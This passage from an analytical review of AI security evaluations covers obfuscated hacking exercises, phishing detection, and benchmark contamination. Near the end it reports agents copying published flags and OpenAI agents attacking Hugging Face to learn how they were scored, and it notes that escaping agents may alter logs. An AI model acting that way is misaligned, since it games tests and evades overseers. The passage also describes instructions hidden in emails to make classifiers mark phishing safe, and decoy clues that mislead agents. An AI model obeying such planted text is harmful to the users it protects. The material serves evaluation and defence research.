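Of the failed runs, 97.9% ended at the token limit, 1.1% after three wrong flags, and 1% at the message limit. Honarvar and colleagues infer that the edits make the agents work harder but don't usually cause reasoning errors. The figures can't establish this, because an agent that has misunderstood the program, or doesn't know how to unpack it, may also keep trying until its tokens run out.

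An agent can run out of tokens on longer code even if it reasons just as well. Limits on total tokens often count the whole conversation again at every step. If the 200,000-token limit here worked that way, a 10,000-token file that stayed in the conversation would use it up in 20 steps.

Running the agents with a much higher limit would separate lack of ability from lack of budget. For any budget t, one can then calculate

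success at budget t = (runs that find the flag within t tokens) / (all runs)

If the curve for obfuscated code stayed flat well beyond 200,000 tokens, more tokens would not help. If it kept rising toward the curve for the originals, the agents mainly needed more tokens.

Results on unedited exercises suggest that the limit of 200,000 tokens was low. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analysed ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, 250 times as high. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, although the researchers counted any gain above one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as improvement. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved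 about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

These tasks were harder than the ones in Evolve-CTF, so the gains may not carry over to obfuscated versions of easy exercises. Testing this directly would cost only about $2,000, based on the average of about $10 per run that AISI paid at the 50-million-token limit. That would cover five runs by each of three models on one obfuscated version of each of the 13 exercises that need more than running a script.

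Some kinds of obfuscation may still stop a model that has enough budget. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026), models had to find internet addresses in code. Renaming, unused code and changes to the program's structure had little effect, and most models still found every address. They failed completely when the code encrypted the addresses with a simple cipher, even though the key was in the same code. PyObfuscator also encrypts text, so the results for Evolve-CTF follow a similar pattern.

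But the barriers to models change quickly. Elastic, a security company, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on obfuscated programs in April 2026 and concluded that models can now undo some kinds of obfuscation in a reasonable time. The newest models tested in Evolve-CTF date from December 2025, so its 28% figure is a poor estimate of what current agents can do.

### Differences between models and reasoning settings

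Honarvar and colleagues ranked the models by a relative score. For each variant, they compared a model's success rate over five runs with every other configuration's. The model got 1 point for a higher rate, half a point for a tie and none for a lower rate, and its score is the average of these points. A score of 50% means that a model did about as well as the others, not that it solved half the variants.

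Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with 60.4% (90% interval 58.5–62.2) and Mistral's Magistral Medium last with 39.5% (37.6–41.4). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 54.6%, DeepSeek V3.2 50.2% and Grok 4 50.1%. The researchers describe performance as broadly similar, but the similarity is partly due to the scoring method, in which each tie pulls the scores toward 50%. Models tied often because nearly all of them solved the original exercises and most failed on the obfuscated ones.

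The table compares the four models that ran at both reasoning settings.

| Model | Default reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.4% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.4% | 52.4% |
| Qwen 3 Max | 48.9% | 47.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 48.4% | 48.8% |

The average change is close to zero, which fits the conclusion that extra reasoning has little effect, but GPT-5.1 improved and Gemini got worse. For each of these models, the confidence intervals for the two settings don't overlap. The token limit may have reduced any benefit, since an agent that uses more tokens on reasoning has fewer left for running commands. Testing both settings at several token limits would show whether this happened.

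### Easy exercises and the limits of the sample

The clean score of 98% reflects how the researchers chose the exercises. They started with 18 Python exercises from Cybench and 20 from InterCode and tried them on four models then among the best, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3. They kept the exercises that the models reliably solved within 200,000 tokens, which left 2 from Cybench and 19 from InterCode. They then dropped five of the InterCode exercises because Evolve-CTF couldn't process the files or automatically check the solution.

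This choice makes sense for measuring the effect of edits, because an exercise that no agent can solve can't become harder. The researchers also ran the originals again with newer models, so lucky successes during selection didn't inflate the clean score. However, the results may not apply to harder exercises. If an edit doubles the work, an agent that normally needs a tenth of its budget can still finish, but one that needs most of its budget will run out. Solutions to the public exercises may also have leaked into the models' training data, and an agent that remembers a solution has less need to understand the edited code.

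Three of the 16 exercises are too easy. The agent only has to run the supplied script, in some cases with a password or other input, so nearly every configuration solved every variant, including the obfuscated ones. Being able to run code makes an agent robust on these exercises, but solving them doesn't show whether it understands the code. Honarvar and colleagues recommend dropping all three from model tests.

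These three exercises also raise the averages. If agents solved them every time, their success rate on the other 13 was about 56% with all four insertions, 45% with renaming added, and 12% after obfuscation. That 12% is far below the published interval of 22.8% to 33.9% for all 16 exercises. The published intervals therefore don't reflect how much the result depends on which exercises are in the sample.

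Many other exercises are now too easy for newer models. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in one of its test suites with only 2.5 million tokens. AISI measures a task's length by the time a human would need, which is 12 hours for the longest task. When several models score close to 100%, the test can't show which is better or how much harder a task would have to be before they failed.

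*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested newer models on Cybench in July 2026, with a cost limit for each attempt. With a limit of $2.10, GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the exercises and DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4%. With a limit of $0.80, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1%. A new version of the Evolve-CTF experiment could therefore probably include many more of Cybench's 18 Python exercises than the two in the original.

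A test built from rewritten exercises would have to count refusals separately. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts in the Cybench test and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106, so their scores of 0% and 9.4% are weak evidence of their ability. An edit could also make an exercise look more or less like a real attack. If that changed how often the model refused, its success rate would change for a reason unrelated to how well it understands code.

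Another option is to make the programs harder. Vals AI, which runs model benchmarks, built a 2026 test from 262 protected programs because existing exercises are often small or use textbook protection. It sets six tasks per program and reports both the share of all 1,572 tasks completed and the share of programs with all six completed. The first measure gives partial credit, which can distinguish between agents that stop at different points without finishing an exercise.

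### Newer agents and misleading clues

Simple edits also had little effect on performance in a test from September 2026. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes an agent that looks for ways to attack other AI agents, starting from their source code. Its developers renamed functions, classes and variables in 20 test cases, removed the comments and moved the relevant file. Before testing the agent, they confirmed that each program still started and that the known attack still worked. The agent's success rate fell from 71.7% to 68.3% after the edits.

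They ran each of the 20 cases three times in each form, for 60 pairs of runs. The agent succeeded both times in 39 pairs and failed both times in 15. It succeeded only before the edits in four pairs and only after them in two. That difference could easily be chance, so the test provides no clear evidence that the edits hurt the agent's performance, but 20 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

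Zhu and colleagues found much larger losses from edits modelled on ordinary software development. Those edits changed the code's structure more deeply, and the agents weren't allowed to run the programs, so either difference could explain the larger losses. Repeating the test with some agents allowed to run the programs and others not would show how much running them helps.

None of these edits targets the way agents search. An attacker could do that by planting false clues instead of clutter. *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) added such clues to web exercises without changing the real vulnerability or its solution. For example, one clue pointed to a fake administrator page, and others made a wrong flag look correct. The researchers wrote all 11 exercises and kept them unpublished until after the test. Without false clues, six models found the flag in 41% of runs.

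Golinelli and colleagues then tested the four strongest models on the five exercises that agents solved most often. Gemma-4 31B still found nearly as many flags, but GPT-OSS 120B typically lost between half and two-thirds of its successes when the clues pointed to a false goal or a tempting but useless page. Even when the agents succeeded, they typically needed about 20 more steps. The agents rarely ran out of time or steps, so higher limits would probably not have prevented most of the failures.

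The results don't support the researchers' conclusion that more capable models resist false clues better. On the five exercises without false clues, DeepSeek-V4 Flash succeeded in 24 of 25 runs, Gemma in 22 and GPT-OSS in 19, yet adding false clues reduced Gemma's success the least. GPT-5 succeeded in all 25 runs without false clues but failed some with them, although it was tested on only the five false clues that had most reduced other models' success.

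Attackers can also exploit an agent's reliance on text searches. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* includes edits that put words from the task description into code that never runs, so that a search for those words also finds the decoy. The researchers applied their 14 types of edit to three software projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and no test result changed. The agents tested with Evolve-CTF relied heavily on searches for words such as "flag", so decoys might harm them more than random insertions did.

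Misleading names could have a similar effect. Evolve-CTF picks new names at random, so they rarely suggest a specific wrong purpose. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes kept deliberately misleading names when it rewrote obfuscated code into a readable form. In part of that study, the model had to answer in one pass without tools. An agent that thought to check could run the code and see that a name didn't match what the function did.

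## Phishing detection across languages and reworded emails

Phishing emails are meant to trick readers into giving away passwords, money or access. Attackers can write them in any language and reword them freely, as long as the emails still persuade people. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, December 2025) introduced LLM-PEA, a set of tests that covers both translated and reworded emails. The paper tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3, which newer models have since replaced. The clearest result is that Claude flagged far more legitimate emails as phishing when they were translated from English into other languages.

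All the emails come from one public collection, which the researchers sampled and altered in several ways.

| Test | Legitimate emails | Phishing emails |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mostly legitimate | 180 | 20 |
| Translated, in each language | 170 | 9 |
| Reworded | 0 | 189 |
| Reworded, with one of six hidden instructions | 0 | 1,134 |
| Original wording, with one hidden instruction | 0 | 1,000 |

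Hasan and colleagues compared three prompts. One asked only for a label, one listed five signs of phishing, and one asked the model to reason step by step. With the list of signs, accuracy on the balanced set was 95% for GPT-4o, 94% for Claude and 88% for Grok. On the mostly legitimate set, the average F1 was 0.79 for the plain prompt, 0.77 for step-by-step reasoning and 0.66 for the list of signs.

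That ranking is not very reliable, because with only 20 phishing emails, each one changes recall by five percentage points. Some of the reported recalls are also impossible, such as 97.5%, which would mean catching 19.5 of the 20 emails.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) gives better evidence that the prompt matters. Litvak tested 11 models with 10 system prompts on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails, all synthetic. GPT-4o-mini missed under 1% of the phishing emails with one prompt and 97% with another that stressed efficiency. Averaged over all 11 models, the prompt to put security first missed 7% of phishing emails but flagged 57% of legitimate ones as phishing.

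### One more phishing email caught, 48 more false alarms

The table shows LLM-PEA's language results as counts instead of percentages. Each cell shows the number of phishing emails caught, out of 9, followed by the number of legitimate emails flagged, out of 170.

| Language | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8 / 17 | 8 / 4 | 9 / 41 |
| Bangla | 8 / 22 | 9 / 52 | 9 / 75 |
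| Chinese | 8 / 24 | 9 / 29 | 9 / 76 |
| Hindi | 9 / 24 | 9 / 42 | 9 / 70 |

Claude's balanced accuracy was lower in Bangla than in English, at 85% compared with 93%. Its recall, which is measured only on phishing emails, rose from 88.9% in English to 100% in Bangla. But it also flagged 61 emails in Bangla compared with 12 in English, and its false positive rate rose from 2.4% to 30.6%.

The change in recall also comes from a single email. The 95% Wilson interval, a range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well, is 57% to 98% for 8 out of 9 and 70% to 100% for 9 out of 9. These results can't show whether Claude's recall changed. The false positive rates are based on 170 emails, and their intervals are far apart, at 1% to 6% in English and 24% to 38% in Bangla.

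GPT-4o's increase from 17 false alarms to between 22 and 24 could be chance. The emails are the same in every language, so counting how many labels changed from "safe" to "phishing" and how many changed the other way would give a more precise answer, but Hasan and colleagues report only the totals.

### The same detector at three rates of phishing

GPT-4o's English results include a precision of 32%, so about two in three of its alarms were false. That figure depends on how much of the mail is phishing. If π is the share of phishing, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

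precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Rearranging the formula recovers the share of phishing in the test from the published scores:

π / (1 − π) = (f / r) × precision / (1 − precision) = (0.10 / 0.889) × (0.32 / 0.68) = 0.053

This gives π = 5.0%, which matches the 9 phishing emails out of 179. With the same recall and false positive rate, GPT-4o's precision would be

- at 50% phishing: 0.889 / (0.889 + 0.10) = 90%
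- at 0.5% phishing: (0.005 × 0.889) / (0.005 × 0.889 + 0.995 × 0.10) = 4.3%

At the lower rate, 50 of 10,000 emails would be phishing. GPT-4o would catch about 44 of them and flag 995 legitimate emails. The next table adds Claude's results.

| Precision when phishing makes up | 50% of emails | 5% of emails | 0.5% of emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 90% | 32% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, English | 97% | 67% | 16% |
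| Claude Sonnet 4, Bangla | 77% | 15% | 1.6% |

Claude's precision in Bangla would look tolerable on a test with equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails. But if 0.5% of emails were phishing, only about one in 60 of the emails it flagged would actually be phishing. The uncertainty about recall hardly affects this result. At the same rate of phishing, GPT-4o's precision in English would be only 3% to 5% for any true recall between 57% and 98%.

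### Language or translation

Hasan and colleagues conclude that the models have "fundamental multilingual limitations". But they translated the emails, apparently by prompting a language model, and the translation may have caused some of the false alarms. Two of their three detection prompts list grammatical errors as a sign of phishing, so a clumsy translation could make a legitimate email look suspicious.

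Research on other subjects suggests that this is a real risk. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) studied machine-translated tests of knowledge and reasoning. It found that translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 points, even after controlling for faults in the English version of a question and for whether the model could solve that version.

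Even a perfect translation may be a poor substitute for local material. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on translated general-knowledge questions and on questions originally written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Scores on the translated questions helped predict results on Swedish entrance and licensing exams, even after accounting for model size and language proficiency. They did not significantly improve predictions for questions about Swedish people and events, although those questions also had a different format.

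Phishing is often specific to a country. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.9 million real phishing emails reported between June 2025 and June 2026. Attackers impersonated the US Social Security Administration more often than any other government body. A Bangla email impersonating that agency would be a poor example of the phishing that people in Bangladesh receive.

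One easy check is to translate the Bangla emails back into English and test Claude on them again. If Claude still flagged about 50 legitimate emails, the likely cause would be the translation. If it flagged only about four, the likely cause would be Bangla itself. Measuring how well a model works for Bangla speakers requires phishing and legitimate emails that people originally wrote in Bangla.

### Reworded emails

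For the rewording test, Hasan and colleagues picked 200 phishing emails that all three models had caught. GPT-4o rewrote them in professional business language, keeping the meaning and the requests, and 189 of the rewrites were usable. GPT-4o then missed 8 of these (4.2%, 95% interval 2% to 8%), Claude missed 24 (12.7%, 9% to 18%) and Grok missed none (0%, 0% to 2%). These estimates are much more precise than the recalls in the language test.

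Grok's perfect score may only reflect how readily it flags emails. It had the most false alarms in the English part of the language test and Claude had the fewest, yet Grok scored higher than Claude here. Rewording legitimate emails in the same way would show whether Grok could still tell them from phishing. The test also started from emails that were easy for every model and reworded each only once, whereas an attacker could keep rewriting an email until it got through.

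In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) used a model to reword 3,300 phishing, spam and legitimate emails. It wrote six versions of each, varying the length and whether the organisation named was real or invented. Rewording lowered Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy, while Gemini-3.1-Pro's stayed the same or rose by up to two points.

The two models also made different kinds of error. Given only the subject and text, Qwen missed 1,190 phishing emails and wrongly flagged 29 legitimate ones, while Gemini missed 33 and wrongly flagged 398. Adding the sender, links and attachment names reduced Gemini's errors to 13 missed phishing emails and 215 wrongly flagged legitimate ones. However, many of these details were synthetic, and the rules for creating them gave phishing emails deceptive domains but allowed legitimate emails to have real ones. This may have made the details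 more helpful than they would be in real mail.

Grouping the versions also helped Toth and colleagues find a wrong label. With the extra details, Gemini classified all seven versions of one "phishing" email as legitimate. They investigated and found that the original was a real inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Without the grouping, this one wrong label would have counted as seven model errors.

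### Instructions hidden in emails

An email can also contain an instruction telling the model to classify the message as safe. Hasan and colleagues added one such instruction to 1,000 phishing emails that had not been reworded. GPT-4o then missed 4.2% of them, Claude 1.3% and Grok 12.3%.

The researchers count all of these misses as successful attacks, but they don't report how many of the same emails each model missed without the instruction. The emails came from the balanced set, and Grok was wrong on 12% of that set, so the instruction may have had little effect on Grok.

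The other test used six copies of each of the 189 reworded emails, each with a different instruction added. Claude missed 33 of these 1,134 emails. It had missed 24 of the 189 without instructions, so it would have missed 144 if the instructions had no effect. The instructions seem to have made Claude more suspicious, perhaps because a legitimate email rarely tells its reader how to classify it. GPT-4o also improved, missing 13 where 48 would be expected. Grok did worse, missing 18 after missing none without the instructions.

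The study's conclusion gives attack success rates of 10% to 40%. The measured rates for rewording and hidden instructions range from 0% to 12.7%.

### Other collections of email

LLM-PEA varies the language and wording of its emails but not their source. Litvak's study shows why testing on emails from another source can be useful. In his main dataset, 98.4% of the legitimate emails linked to the sender's own domain. When instructed to check for this match, GPT-4o-mini had a recall of 93.7% and a false positive rate of 3.8%.

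Litvak then tested 100 legitimate emails that linked to domains other than the sender's, as emails about shared documents and online meetings often do. GPT-4o-mini flagged 72 as phishing. It also caught only 30% of the 73 phishing emails in which the attacker used one domain for both the sender and the link. Comparing the two domains had worked mainly because of how the main set was made.

A model's accuracy can also vary widely between sets of phishing emails. In *Can MLLMs Detect Phishing?* (2025), GPT-4o had an accuracy of 40% on one set and 0.2% on another, while GPT-5 had 84% and 28.5% on the same two. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least 99% on all three sets in the study. For every model, accuracy and the miss rate add up to 100%, which suggests that the sets contain no legitimate emails and so can't be used to measure false alarms.

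Tests that use only text also leave out some current phishing methods. Park and colleagues found that emails with PDF attachments had much shorter messages, because the PDF often contained the deceptive content. Among invoice-themed phishing emails, the share asking the reader to phone or use a messaging service rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. A detector that relies on suspicious links would have little evidence to use in such emails.

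### Correcting the text before classification

Some attackers misspell words or run them together so that a detector won't recognise them. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, tried to undo this by correcting spelling and splitting joined words before classification. They used conventional classifiers, not large language models, but the same cleaning could precede any detector.

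The table shows the results for the paper's best classifier, a small neural network, with standard cleaning and with the two extra steps. The figures for altered emails are calculated from the published counts, assuming that emails on which the attack failed were still detected.

| Test emails | Legitimate | Phishing | Standard cleaning | Extra cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same period as the training data | 24,000 | 5,500 | F1 99.2% | F1 99.5% |
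| Later period | 22,458 | 4,491 | F1 86.6% | F1 84.4% |
| Written by ChatGPT or Llama 3 | 0 | 88 | 97.7% caught | 100% caught |
| Altered by character edits | 0 | 498 | 40% caught | 78% caught |

The extra cleaning seems to help slightly on emails from the same period. On later emails, it caught about 136 more phishing emails but raised about 435 more false alarms. F1 on the later emails rose in only nine of the 15 combinations of classifier and text representation that Kulal and colleagues tried, although they report that the cleaning consistently improved results.

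Results on the model-written emails are also mixed. Four of the five classifiers that used the same text representation as the best one caught fewer of these emails after the extra cleaning, and one of those four went from catching 93% of them to 47%.

All the legitimate emails came from Enron employees between 1997 and 2002, while the phishing emails came from other collections and later years. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising Enron's vocabulary. Even the later test doesn't measure how often a classifier would mistake other people's legitimate emails for phishing.

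The largest gain was on altered emails, but that test measured protection only against an attacker who doesn't know about the cleaning. The attack software searched for character edits that fooled the classifier, and the researchers cleaned the successful emails afterwards. When Sun and colleagues optimised new attacks against their fine-tuned vulnerability detector, most of its apparent protection disappeared.

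A fairer test would attack the whole system, including the cleaning step. Each edited email would go through spelling correction and word splitting before reaching the classifier, and the search would keep only edits that still changed the final answer. It should also allow edits that a spelling corrector is unlikely to undo, such as replacing one correctly spelled word with another. Testers would attack the system using the same phishing emails with and without the extra cleaning, and check that people could still understand the altered versions. They would also need unaltered legitimate emails from several organisations, including some with unusual names and technical terms, because a spelling corrector can damage legitimate emails too.

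## Checking whether a model has seen the test

Testing a model on a second dataset is informative only if the model hasn't already learned the answers to both. Most security datasets are public, and companies train large models on vast amounts of public text and code. If a model has memorised a share m of a test's answers and gets a share a of the remaining questions right, then

score = m + (1 − m) × a

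A model that has memorised half of each of two datasets and gets 60% of the other questions right scores 80% on both. The matching scores look like good transfer, and adding a third half-memorised dataset would strengthen that impression.

### How answers reach a model

Data leakage occurs when a model is trained on test material or close copies of it. This can happen during pretraining, the initial training on general text, or during fine-tuning. A team can usually search its own fine-tuning data for test questions, but can rarely search the pretraining data. An agent with web access can also look up answers during the test, even if its training data contained no test material.

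*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts these routes into five types by what the model receives. The table adds a security example of each.

| Type | What the model receives | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test question, even if translated or reworded | A PrimeVul function with its label | Keep the test private |
| Derivative | The material behind the question | The CVE record that a question is based on | Track sources, or combine several in one question |
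| Temporal | The outcome it is supposed to predict | News that attackers exploited a certain flaw | Ask about events after the training data ends |
| Distributional | Many similar questions | Test programs generated from one template | Alter the questions but keep the task the same |
| Acquired | An answer found during the test | A published solution to a hacking exercise | Isolate the agent and read its logs |

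The taxonomy doesn't separate pretraining from fine-tuning, and it counts leaks in fine-tuning as direct or derivative. Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination. This is slightly too strong, because it also prevents a web search from finding unpublished answers. But a search could still find the CVE record behind a private question, and the model may have learned that record in training.

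### Nine common pitfalls

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls. The counts below include papers that the reviewers judged only partly or probably affected.

| Pitfall | Papers affected | Papers that discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete details of the model version | 62 | 0 |
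| Data leakage | 47 | 10 |
| Conclusions about models that nobody tested | 34 | 5 |
| Inputs too long for the model, so part is cut off | 24 | 10 |
| Prompts that don't suit the model or task | 23 | 5 |
| Reliance on spurious features | 22 | 2 |
| Internet training data not checked for planted text | 20 | 0 |
| Unchecked labels written by a model | 15 | 9 |
| Training on text written by other models | at least 10 | 0 |

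Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls the reviewers found. The share is low partly because no paper discussed its incomplete version details, presumably because a team that noticed the problem would have added the details instead. Excluding that pitfall, the share is about 21%.

The leakage count is also less certain than it looks. For 27 of the 47 papers, the reviewers had no direct evidence of leakage but considered it likely, for example because a dataset was public before the model's training cutoff.

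The missing version details make leakage harder to investigate, because readers need the exact version to look up when a model's training data ends. Versions can also behave very differently. In a test on hateful posts, one version of GPT-4 caught 82% and another caught 41%.

### How much a leak can raise a score

Evertz and colleagues then leaked test data on purpose. They fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small code model, on three vulnerability datasets: Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul. For each dataset, they trained one version without test data and five with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the test set added to the training data. Leaking 20% raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and F1 rose almost linearly as the leaked share grew.

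Simple memorisation would have about this effect. By the formula above, a model that would otherwise get half the questions right would gain 10 points of accuracy by memorising a fifth of the answers.

The experiment is good evidence about leaks in fine-tuning, but it can't be used to correct a commercial model's score. Fine-tuning showed CodeT5+ each leaked function ten times, always with its label. Pretraining data may include a function only once, in a project's source code, with nothing to indicate that it is vulnerable.

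### Asking the model for the answer

One check is to give the model too little information to solve the problem and see whether it answers correctly anyway. Xiong and Zhang (2026) did this in *Sifting the Noise*, a study of agents that separate real vulnerabilities from the false alarms of static analysers. Their main dataset, the OWASP Benchmark, has 2,740 small Java programs, 1,415 of them vulnerable. They gave three models only a file name, such as `BenchmarkTest00171`, and asked whether the program was vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 51.6% of the time, GPT-5 51.0% and DeepSeek Chat 49.8%.

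These results are at chance level, since answering "vulnerable" every time would also score 51.6%. If Xiong and Zhang asked about all 2,740 programs, the margin of error is about two points, so Claude could still have memorised up to about 7% of the labels.

The check makes it unlikely that the models had learned a list of file names and labels. They could still have been familiar with the code, since a model might recognise a program, or the template behind it, only when it reads the program. Xiong and Zhang also searched 15,636 agent logs for phrases such as "I've seen this before" and found none, but a model can rely on memory without mentioning it.

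Evertz and colleagues tested whether models had memorised a dataset's text, rather than its labels. They took 100 functions and 100 commit messages (developers' notes on code changes) from PrimeVul. For each item, they gave seven models (including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3) the project's name, the identifier of the change and the first half of the text, and asked for the rest. No model completed any item, even when a 75% overlap in words counted as a match. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 complete commit messages, in case its safety training was stopping it from reproducing memorised text, but this made no difference.

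Evertz and colleagues go too far in calling this strong evidence that leakage is unlikely. Finding no matches in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. More importantly, a model may have learned from a text without being able to recite it. PrimeVul's functions come from some of the best-known open-source projects, and Evertz and colleagues were surprised by the result. They also found no trace of these projects in the web archives listed in the paper on GPT-3. But GPT-3, from 2020, is much older than the models they tested, so this is weak evidence about the newer models' training data.

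### Searching the training data

A team that trains its own model can compare the training text with the test directly. Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026), in *MiST*, did so when they adapted two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, to cybersecurity. They took three precautions:

- They removed some of the source records behind the tests, including certain CVE records and code changes that appear in PrimeVul's test set.
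- They avoided multiple-choice questions in the training data they generated, because most of the tests use that format.
- They deleted any training example that shared a sequence of 13 words with a test, ignoring capital letters and punctuation.

The whole procedure removed about 3.78% of the candidate training examples. The filter also compared the training data with the tests' instructions, and a single shared phrase was enough to delete an example, so this percentage doesn't measure how many test answers would have leaked.

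Matching 13-word sequences catches exact copies but is easy to evade. A 25-word question contains 13 such sequences, and all of them include the middle word, so changing that word gets the question past the filter.

Ovadia and colleagues used another model to paraphrase MiST's source documents. If a test question came from one of those documents, a paraphrase could teach the model the answer without sharing 13 words in a row with the question. Removing the source records first is therefore the more important precaution, but it covered only some of the tests. The training data also included public lists of weaknesses and attack techniques, which many security tests draw on.

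Whether such overlap is unfair depends on what the test is meant to measure. Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only if it lets a model score well without the ability being tested. Learning the CWE list is legitimate preparation for a quiz on weakness types, but it could inflate scores on a test of reasoning about unfamiliar weaknesses.

The filter also couldn't cover Qwen3's original training data. Leaks there would affect both MiST and the Qwen3 models it was compared with, so they are more likely to inflate both scores than to explain MiST's lead. For the smaller model, the average score rose from 48.6% to 61.7%. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that some test content may have leaked in paraphrased form.

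### Comparing older and newer vulnerabilities

When the training data is secret, testers can compare a model's results on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If the model does better on the earlier ones, it may have learned about them in training. Evertz and colleagues recommend this comparison, but they write that a large drop after the cutoff may indicate the absence of leakage. They probably meant its presence, since leakage would cause such a drop.

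*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Newer models have since superseded all nine. The benchmark's 346 tasks are based on 12 deliberately vulnerable web systems and cover successive stages of an attack, from listing possible weaknesses to repairing an exploit, the code that carries out the attack. The table gives the average scores of the nine models, on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated from the published results.

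| Stage | Disclosed before the cutoff | Disclosed later or without a CVE | Models that did better on the older group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding possible weaknesses | 0.37 | 0.17 | 9 of 9 |
| Ruling out those that don't apply | 0.58 | 0.49 | 7 of 9 |
| Choosing what to attack next | 0.45 | 0.31 | 7 of 9 |
| Writing a working exploit | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0 of 9 |
| Repairing a broken exploit | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1 of 9 |

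Yang and colleagues report no consistent advantage for older vulnerabilities. That is true of the five stages taken together, but the results within some stages were consistent. All nine models were better at finding older vulnerabilities and worse at writing exploits for them.

Neither pattern is good evidence for or against leakage, because the groups differ in more than age. The newer group also contains 83 weaknesses without a CVE, such as weak passwords and configuration mistakes. For Claude 3.7, that group has 96 entries, so only 13 are vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's cutoff. Weaknesses without a CVE are harder to find because no standard record describes them, but some may be easier to exploit. The models also wrote web search queries to find weaknesses, so the first row may partly reflect how much is online about each one.

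The nine models have different training cutoffs, which allows a better comparison. GPT-3.5's training data ends in September 2021 and Claude 3.7's in October 2024, and 123 of the CVEs fall between those dates. If Claude's lead over GPT-3.5 were larger on these 123 than on the 72 older ones, exposure in training would be a plausible reason. Both models would be tested on the same vulnerabilities, so differences in difficulty would matter much less.

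### Answers found during the test

None of these checks can detect an answer that an agent looks up while it works. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) measured this in *CTFusion* on 180 hacking exercises from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. They ran three models in an agent called D-CIPHER, with up to three attempts at each exercise. Adding web search raised the success rate from 12.59% to 24.07%.

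The logs contained 71 cases in which the agent used published answers. It copied the flag in 63 and followed a published solution in eight. In one case, it installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every flag, and printed the one it needed. The higher success rate amounts to 62 more solved exercises across the three models, so published answers could account for the entire gain.

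Web access doesn't always have this effect. Xiong and Zhang disabled browsing in their main tests to stop agents from finding the answers. When they turned it on for 50 false alarms, one agent identified 41 of them, compared with 43 without browsing.

Lee and colleagues' solution is to enter agents in live competitions, before anyone has published the answers. Their software, CTFusion, runs all the agents under one team account. It hides each agent's progress from the others and submits only the first correct flag for each exercise, so the agents hardly affect the competition. In five competitions in 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, run with two kinds of agent, solved an average of 6.3% of the exercises. The same combinations had solved 14.4% of the older exercises.

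Leakage may explain part of that gap, but the live exercises may also have been harder. Public ratings suggest the competitions were about equally difficult, though Lee and colleagues consider the ratings only a rough guide and say they can't separate the two causes.

They also told D-CIPHER not to use anything it had learned about the exercises in training. Its success rate on the older ones fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, which they take as a sign of leakage. However, a model can't reliably ignore what it has learned, and the instruction may have discouraged it from using ordinary security knowledge too. The difference is 14 successes out of 360, which could be chance.

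During a live exercise, a model has no published solution to copy, but the exercise may still resemble older ones that the model learned in training. Once the competition ends and players publish their solutions, nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions.

Cutting off web access is simpler, but a capable agent may get around this. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. Angulo and colleagues recommend monitoring the external connection separately, because an agent that breaks out may also alter its own logs.

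### A high score on newer code

A model can still score highly when tested on newer material. Xiong and Zhang ran the static analyser CodeQL on five C and C++ projects, including the video player mpv, and sampled 50 of its alerts. They used versions of the code from just before security fixes made between January and March 2026, about 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training cutoff. Two people labelled 22 of the alerts as false alarms and 28 as real problems.

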